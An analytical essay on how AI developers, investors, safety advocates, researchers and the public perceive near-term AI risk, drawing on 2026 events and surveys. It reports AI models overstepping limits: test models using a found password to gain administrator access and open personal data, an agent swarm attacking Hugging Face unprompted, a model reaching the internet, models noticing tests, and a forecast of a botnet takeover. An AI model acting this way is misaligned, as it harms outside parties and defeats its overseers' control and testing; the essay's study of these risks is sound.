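# How AI developers, investors, safety advocates and the public judge near-term AI risk

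## The groups, the risks and the ways of measuring perception

In November 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before such a sale, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

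Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which can differ from the actual risk. A perception gap is a measured difference between two groups' judgements of the same risk. Social scientists looked for such gaps long before generative AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that in earlier surveys on new technologies such as synthetic biology, the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. AI doesn't fit that pattern well, because some of the gravest warnings about it come from people who build or fund it.

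### Who belongs to which group

Developers are the leaders and staff of companies that build generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code and other content. Investors are venture capital firms, fund managers, shareholders and the analysts who advise them. Safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who work mainly to reduce severe harm from AI. The public is everyone else, though surveys of the public usually cover adults in one country.

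AI researchers, meaning people who publish research on AI, are a separate group here because most of them work at universities rather than at AI companies. Present-harms critics are also a separate group. They hold that bias, surveillance, damage to working lives and similar harms deserve priority over speculative catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to that position when they urge policymakers to work on risks that already worry the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

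One person can belong to several of these groups. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acted as safety advocates by signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask for a slowdown now, as Nolan stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

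About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the employee open letter, or roughly 4% of the three companies' combined staff. These figures come from a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the headcounts on LinkedIn. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The letter is therefore good evidence that some people at the top of these companies are worried, but poor evidence of what the typical employee thinks, since those who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, never seen it or preferred not to sign in public.

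Investors and safety advocates also overlap. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including Anthropic and DeepMind, because he thought AI was a threat. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but had come to think the plan had failed (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He also helped start two organisations that work on such threats, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute (Hsu, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*).

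Money now flows the other way as well. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the share sale. Many employees will also become rich enough to make large gifts, although most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody yet knows which causes they will choose. But any safety group that accepts their money will owe part of its budget to the value of a company whose products it may need to criticise.

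University researchers have had that problem for years. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of papers from ten top AI conferences and found that large technology companies had funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. That figure is a minimum, because it leaves out funding that authors did not acknowledge. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. In 2024, the share was more than a third.

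Ties look even closer on broader measures. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had an author with financial links to the big technology companies. Readers might turn to these papers for an independent view of the risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces a 2020 result by Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point taken money from such companies or worked for them. None of these figures shows that the money changed anyone's opinion, and Bosten and Kleinberg note that a conflict of interest exists whether or not the person acts on it. Their count also treats a paper as tied to a company if it has even one company author, and papers written only by company authors made up just 2.68% of the total.

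Investors also disagree with one another. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) sorts them into seven types by the danger they put first. "Safety first" investors fear catastrophe and loss of control, "growth first" investors fear moving too slowly, and "capital discipline" investors fear that spending on AI has run far ahead of returns. Caldecott and his colleagues based the types on positions they saw in public debate and did not count how many investors hold each. Caldecott says that few investors have worked out their beliefs about AI. At least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to figures The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took from PitchBook, a database of private investment, although venture firms used to regard backing direct competitors as a conflict of interest. Investing in both companies is a bet on the industry and does not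 show which one an investor considers safer.

### What counts as a near-term risk

Near-term risk is harm from AI that could occur within about five years. It comes in three kinds.

Present social harms, which already affect people, include fraud, disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Operational risk is the risk of ordinary business loss from failures, security breaches, lawsuits or outages, and it falls first on companies, their customers and their shareholders. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. Many safety advocates think the most likely route to such outcomes is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

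A single event can belong to all three. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to obtain administrator access, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. For that individual, this was a breach of privacy. A shareholder could reasonably classify it as a legal liability, and a safety advocate would see a small precursor to loss of control, even though Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Some apparent disagreement about AI risk is disagreement about how to classify such events.

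Writers on AI policy commonly contrast "near-term" harms such as bias with "long-term" ones such as a machine takeover, and extinction used to fall in the second group. In March 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues still described the concerns of AI safety researchers as "long-term, speculative risks". Some insiders no longer regard extinction as a long-term risk. The State of AI, an online publication, reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the decade" above 10%.

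The timetable is shorter because AI may automate AI research. Models already write much of the code at the leading companies. If they also come to design experiments and train their successors, each generation could speed up work on the next. Progress that once took years might then take months, while the people who test and correct the systems would still work at the same pace as before. "Pacing the Frontier" says the leading companies believe they could be close to this point.

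P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and it is often given without a date. Nolan gives Amodei's as between 10% and 25% with no deadline, so nobody can derive a five-year risk from it. Hubinger's "decade" could end in 2030 or in 2036, and if it ends in 2036, only part of the 10% falls within the near term. These are also the judgements of people at one company. They do not establish that catastrophe is close, but they do mean that "near-term" risks can no longer be assumed to be small. A critic may use the phrase for biased hiring software while an engineer uses it for extinction, and the two may not notice at first that they are discussing different things.

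### Stated and revealed perception

Surveys and public statements record what people say about a risk, which is their stated perception. Their revealed perception is what their spending, prices or conduct imply about the risk, and evidence of it comes from markets and budgets.

A survey puts the same question to many people, so it is the only one of these instruments that can measure a gap between groups directly. Its results depend on wording and on who replies, and researchers dispute whether asking for the probability of extinction yields anything useful. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024 and report a response rate of 7.6%. That figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire; the 4,260 responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to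 represent the field perfectly. A large sample does not correct this self-selection. Survey results also go out of date, and this survey appeared about twenty months after the last response came in, by which time AI systems had changed a great deal.

Public statements are more recent and more detailed, but people make them for a purpose, which may lead them to understate the risk. Mowshowitz, who supports "Pacing the Frontier", thinks that a key phrase in it, "address emerging risks", is deliberately ambiguous so that people with very different fears could all sign. The purpose may also lead people to overstate the risk. The State of AI argued that talk of existential risk had for years done Anthropic very little harm and had helped distinguish its product from its rivals'. Both pressures can act on the same speaker, so a reader cannot correct for them by adjusting every statement by the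 same amount.

Legal documents ought to be more reliable, because a company that misleads its shareholders can face a lawsuit. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word the danger of ending civilisation. The section on risk factors, the warnings that securities law requires a company to give to buyers of its shares, ran to about 69,800 words by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length is weak evidence of how worried a company is, though, because leaving out a danger can be expensive and listing an unnecessary one costs almost nothing. Lawyers therefore include whatever might matter, and they need not attach a probability to any of it. The warnings are also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains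 that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders and said little about dangers to everyone else.

Prices and spending are useful measures because people back them with money, but they are hard to interpret because people spend money for several reasons at once. Someone who buys shares in an AI developer may think catastrophe unlikely, may think it likely but expect a profit first, or may never have considered it. An observer who saw only Tallinn's investments would have mistaken him for an optimist.

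Conduct is no easier to interpret. If a developer says that AI could kill everyone and goes on building it, the warning may be insincere. Or the developer may expect rivals to build the same thing regardless, and believe that stopping alone would remove a careful competitor without removing the danger. "Pacing the Frontier" makes a similar argument, saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In the second case, the developer's conduct reflects a belief about other people as much as a belief about AI. A mismatch between words and conduct is a reason to look further, but it does not settle which to trust.

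### Probability, severity and tolerance

Two people can agree on how likely a harm is and still react to it in opposite ways, a difficulty that even perfect measurements would not remove. For example, a fund manager and a hospital director might both see a 5% chance that, within five years, criminals will use AI to shut down a region's hospitals for a week, but the manager might call that risk negligible while the director calls it intolerable.

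The manager and the director may agree about the probability but disagree about the severity, because they have different losses in mind. The manager is thinking of a hospital software supplier that makes up 1% of the fund. If its shares lost half their value, the fund would lose 0.5%, so a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of 0.025%. The director is thinking of patients and estimates that 200 would die.

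Suppose the manager now accepts the figure of 200 deaths. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the severity, 0.05 × 200, or 10 deaths. The manager believes that the same AI tools will save more than ten lives through better diagnosis over the five years, and so accepts the risk. The director instead sets a ceiling of one chance in a thousand for any disaster that could kill more than a hundred people, because the patients never agreed to the gamble. A 5% chance is fifty times that ceiling, so the director rejects the risk. They now share every estimate of the harm, and could also share the estimate of lives saved, but they differ in tolerance, which is how much risk a person will accept, for what benefit and on whose behalf.

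A perception gap can come from a difference over any of these three, and the way to close it depends on which one. Records of past attacks help in judging probability, and studies of what happens to patients when hospital computers fail help in judging severity, but neither can establish that the director should give up the ceiling. Survey questions often combine the three. Someone who reports being "very worried" about AI may think harm is likely, or think it unlikely but terrible, or object to bearing any risk for the profit of others. Asking what worries a person most produces a ranking of worries, not an estimate of how probable each harm is.

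The same distinction helps with arguments about extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, criticised "Pacing the Frontier" as too mild, in remarks that thezvi reproduced. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. His argument is about how much risk to tolerate, and it doesn't depend on which estimate is right, because even a 2% chance of collapse would be too high for a bridge.

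There are fair objections to the comparison. Drivers can take another road, but society has no other way to get whatever benefits AI might bring. No single authority can halt AI development worldwide the way one can close a bridge. Engineers can also check their estimates against thousands of other bridges, while an estimate of extinction risk rests on judgement, so a sceptic may reject the 2% itself. But anyone who accepts the 2% and wants to carry on needs to explain why a risk that would close a bridge is acceptable for AI, and they can't do that by improving the forecast.

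## How people at AI companies judge the risk

Some people who build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) put the chance of catastrophe well above 2% and keep building them. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, decided to stop and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. His public explanation drew unusually direct replies from current and former employees of the leading companies.

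### The Coxon resignation and the replies

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

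Coxon also wrote, in posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers use more sensible-sounding words with the press than in private. He gave no probability and did not say how many colleagues he meant. "Could" might mean one chance in two or one in a thousand, so his posts don't show how large insiders think the risk is.

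Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from making Anthropic look powerful, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he argued that a company under pressure to race will end up cutting corners and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China can help it justify doing so. He added that models now detect when someone is testing them. If that is right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

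He told CNN that he was more afraid of AI being used to make itself more intelligent than of anything current models can do. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

Within hours Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. That phrase most naturally means the ten years to September 2036, a later deadline than Coxon's "end of the decade". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 5% over the first five. Hubinger did not say how he spreads the risk over time. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research very soon might put most of it in the early years.

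In the same post, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. Nobody can check his 10% estimate, but he manages the relevant work, so he is about as well placed as anyone to know whether a plan exists.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. He said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Anna Wang, an Anthropic employee who used to work at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe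 they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no probability estimate for literal extinction, but thought that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity would need luck to avoid the many ways AI could go badly. Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing by offering to give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

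These replies show that the fear is sincere and widespread enough for several people to describe it independently, but they are a poor guide to how afraid people at AI companies are on average. People who agreed with Coxon had a reason to join in, while colleagues who disagreed could ignore the thread. Hubinger, Marks and Turner also work, or worked, on safety, which attracts people who already think the danger is serious. Marks's remark about seniority is consistent with the July open letter, which several of the companies' chief scientists signed. Senior people may be more worried because they see more of what unreleased models can do, or they may just feel freer to sign public statements.

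### From the July letter to the call for a slowdown

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a milder warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society may need "the option to buy time". Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The number of signatories later passed 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

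On the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. So nearly a quarter of the early supporters withheld their names, even though the request was cautious and some of their own bosses had signed it. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may value their privacy.

Signatories added a wide range of comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to build better AI feeds on itself like a nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and wanted companies to start designing them before the government got involved. Signing therefore shows that someone wants a way to slow down,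 but not how likely they think disaster is. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Anthropic had already written in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Its condition, quoted by Nolan in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), was that well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms. OpenAI had taken a different position in a report published one day earlier, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

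On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued, this time without conditions, that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

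That forecast is narrower than Hubinger's and easier to test. By September 2027 researchers should be able to judge whether agents have reached the level of skill Amodei described, even if no such attack has happened. The forecast also shows that a developer's most pressing worry can be something other than extinction. Damage on that scale would be more like a very bad operational loss spread across the economy, until it began to disable hospitals, power grids or banks.

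Amodei also said he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

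The essay shows that Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of development more than about the odds of success. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had warned against "doomerism" and said he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. In the autumn he still thought developers could build AI safely, but no longer at the current speed.

Newspapers soon reported that the heads of rival companies had joined his call. What each of them endorsed was limited:

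- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and said that his company would also give access to external evaluators, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.
- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.
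- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on the need for a slower pace, as Isaac reported for The New York Times in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

Only Altman made a specific promise, and it covered one of Amodei's three steps. In these statements, no one committed to the 6-to-12-month forecast or to a particular speed limit. But by September, the heads of four leading developers had said publicly that progress was too fast.

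### Developers who see a manageable problem

Other builders think engineers can solve the problem as they go. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, said that "human willpower is capable of figuring out how to safely scale these models", as Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026). Scaling a model means making it more capable, mainly by using more computing power. Krishnaswamy thought open models offer one way to do this safely. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then run, study and change the model.

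Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also argued in July that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Similar reasoning is familiar in software security. A hospital or a bank can use an open model to search its own systems for weaknesses without sending sensitive data to anyone else or waiting for an AI company's permission. Thousands of outside researchers can also look for faults in the model itself. If defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, wider access makes people safer.

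But attackers can download the same model and strip out its safeguards, and no developer can recall the weights once people have copied them. Whether open models help on balance depends on whether defenders or attackers act faster, which may differ between fields. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly. The argument for open models also deals mainly with misuse by people. Outside inspection might reveal that a model has goals of its own, but inspection alone would not remove them.

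In July, Hassabis proposed a different remedy, a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release, voluntarily at first, and its reviews could later become binding. On this view, advanced AI is like other dangerous products that society has learned to test and license. In September, Hassabis agreed that the pace should slow, which suggests that a developer can think the problem is manageable but that managing it takes longer than the race allows.

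Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a more technical reason for confidence. They argue that more powerful models are better at following their users' intentions most of the time, though they concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model fails to do so. A falling error rate is progress, but total harm could still rise if people use the models more or if each failure does more damage. Suppose a new model goes seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, where the old one did so in one out of 1,000. If people give the new model a hundred times as many tasks, they will see ten times as many serious failures, and each may do more damage.

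Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that researchers will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. This argument has some merit, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so people might be able to verify safety research they could not have done themselves. But they would be relying on a system whose own alignment is in doubt. Pachocki also called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

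Engineers have made aircraft and power stations much safer by studying failures and correcting their causes. The optimists' case is strongest if AI can be made safer in the same way, which requires failures to stay small enough to learn from. The attack on Hugging Face gives them some support, since the company detected and contained it without knowing where it came from. Coxon and Hubinger worry about a failure that leaves nobody able to correct its causes. The two camps could agree on every incident so far and still disagree about whether people will be able to recover from the failures of the next generation of systems.

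### The case for building anyway

Many insiders believe the danger is serious, so they need a reason to keep building AI. Amodei gave the fullest one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026 together with a plan for legislation. Part of his argument rests on AI's benefits. He had written in September that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his own father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. On that view, people would also die if AI were delayed. He also argued that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

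The rest of the argument, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", is about what a careful company can do at the frontier. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure. In his view, the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so he rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds.

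This argument rests on a comparison with a world without Anthropic. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe in that world. Anthropic spreads better practices, which lowers the probability by *r*, and speeds up the race, which raises it by *a*. The actual risk is then *q* − *r* + *a*, so the company makes the world safer only if *r* is larger than *a*. Amodei acknowledges both effects, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

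Altman promised access for evaluators on the same day that Amodei did, which is some evidence of a race to the top. Coxon's account of colleagues locked in a race is evidence of the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei was judging his own work when he concluded that his company's record "validates the overall strategy".

Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the idea that *r* could be large. He left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. He told Mills that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled and that the top companies should not put their vast computing power into better models. He also said that employees involved in scaling "are doing something wrong". If no developer knows how to make scaling safe, a careful company has little to teach the others and mainly speeds up AI development.

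The usual reply to Kokotajlo's charge is that an engineer who refuses will be replaced by someone less worried. That is probably true for one engineer, but it is much less convincing for a large group, since a company that lost its chief scientist and many of its best researchers at once would struggle to carry on at the same speed. However, a mass refusal would not bind companies in other countries, and it would leave the most dangerous work to the people who worry least. The reply also doesn't address the moral part of the charge, because a person can be wrong to help with something even if someone else would have done it instead.

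Coxon took a middle position. He asked researchers whether they should keep working quietly "because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment to "call for different conditions". Staff who threatened to leave unless their companies met certain terms could influence the work without abandoning it.

Amodei and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether alignment methods can catch up with capabilities. Hubinger admits that there is no plan yet, which supports Kokotajlo's view of the present. Amodei's belief that safe development is possible is a forecast. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but the company has a mixed record on such promises.

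### What the companies have done

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules requiring stronger safeguards for more powerful models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, the rules "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models became too powerful for its safeguards. They also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some measurable thresholds with looser descriptions, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later.

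In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment. It now publishes non-binding safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued. The research organisation GovAI largely accepted that defence. It noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest constraint was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that companies that had modelled their rules on Anthropic's might now abandon them.

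*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concluded that Anthropic could still pause but had freed itself from any obligation to do so, and that in practice its investors would not let it stop alone. Later events reflect better on the company than that conclusion did. Anthropic paused some training in the summer, after its models had acted without authorisation. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

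The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). These steps take money and time, so they are better evidence of concern than an essay. But they are small compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, and Anthropic can reverse them at any time.

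OpenAI has mostly paused work after problems with its models. In August it said that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and it paused some training while it investigated what its agents had done. Some in the industry credited the July letter for this. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether it was a success story for the letter and suggested pausing "proactively" next time (Fortune, 2026). The letter and the attack on Hugging Face came within days of each other, so there is no way to tell which mattered more. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

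Pausing training does not address the models that a company has already built and kept internal. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Nolan reported that after the attack, the company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it did not protect Hugging Face. A company could also use an unreleased model to work on its successor, which the July letter warns about.

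## How AI researchers at large judge the risk

The warnings from inside AI companies come from people who chose to speak, and most researchers never issue a statement about extinction. Surveys are therefore a better way to learn whether the wider field shares those fears. Researchers answered different questions in two large surveys from 2024, so both results can be right even though they seem to conflict. About 3% of researchers in one survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, while over half in the other put the chance of extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10% or more.

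### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), expected AI researchers to think very differently from the public. The team collected 43,325 AI papers that had appeared online since January 2020 and emailed a random sample of their authors. The survey ran for a month, until 22 July 2024. Of the 4,260 people who gave usable answers, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Among those who named a country, a quarter worked in the United States and only 8% in China. The questionnaire was in English, so the results are a weak guide to opinion among Chinese researchers.

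About 87% of these researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Part of the gap arises because 15% of the public gave neither answer, compared with 4% of the researchers. Among those who took a position, about 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 24.

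Most of the disagreement is about benefits. In the British survey, 36% of people said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. When both groups chose possible harms from a list, they picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while researchers ranked reduced social contact fourth. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers worldwide with the British public, but they found that researchers based in the UK did not differ much from the rest. They also point to a Pew Research Center survey in which experts were more optimistic than the public but both groups wanted more regulation. A person who expects nothing good from AI has no reason to accept even a small risk, so people who agree about the harms can still disagree about policy because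 they expect different benefits.

The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. Team members sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. Malicious use came first, with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 125 people, about as many as said that people use AI too much.

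The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. It had separate ones for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and it could have put a researcher who fears loss of control in any of them. Adding all five gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because some answers carry more than one of these labels and others have little to do with catastrophe. One person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most mental work, was "the most interesting one". Merging categories would also raise the total for more ordinary worries, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Whether both sets of categories are merged or kept separate, researchers in 2024 worried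 more about how people would use AI than about AI acting by itself.

Researchers' main worries varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Just over half agreed that it is, and 24% disagreed. Believers were more likely than non-believers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This combination of fear and eagerness is familiar among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

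### Researchers in companies and at universities

Researchers who worked in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is consistent with an industry salary making people more relaxed, or with relaxed people being more willing to take such jobs. But researchers in firms named hype as a worry more often than other researchers did (7% against 4%), and also jobs (9% against 7%). The team's statistical test found that the difference over hype was very unlikely to be due to chance. The team reports no such test for jobs, where the gap is smaller. Almost nobody in a firm named environmental damage, compared with 2% of researchers at universities.

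Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers to other questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on text or images. Similar shares of each group thought that most people do not understand AI's risks and that computer scientists understand them best. Two thirds of the whole sample wanted the people who create AI systems to be held responsible for the effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

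These results cannot be used to test the claim by Anthropic's Samuel Marks that concern rises with seniority at the leading developers, because "industry" here covers researchers at every kind of company, and only a small share of them build frontier models. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. Their evidence is mostly the great variety of worries, which is a poor measure of uncertainty because people can give different answers and each be sure of their own.

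### The probability of extinction

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in top AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or to equally lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

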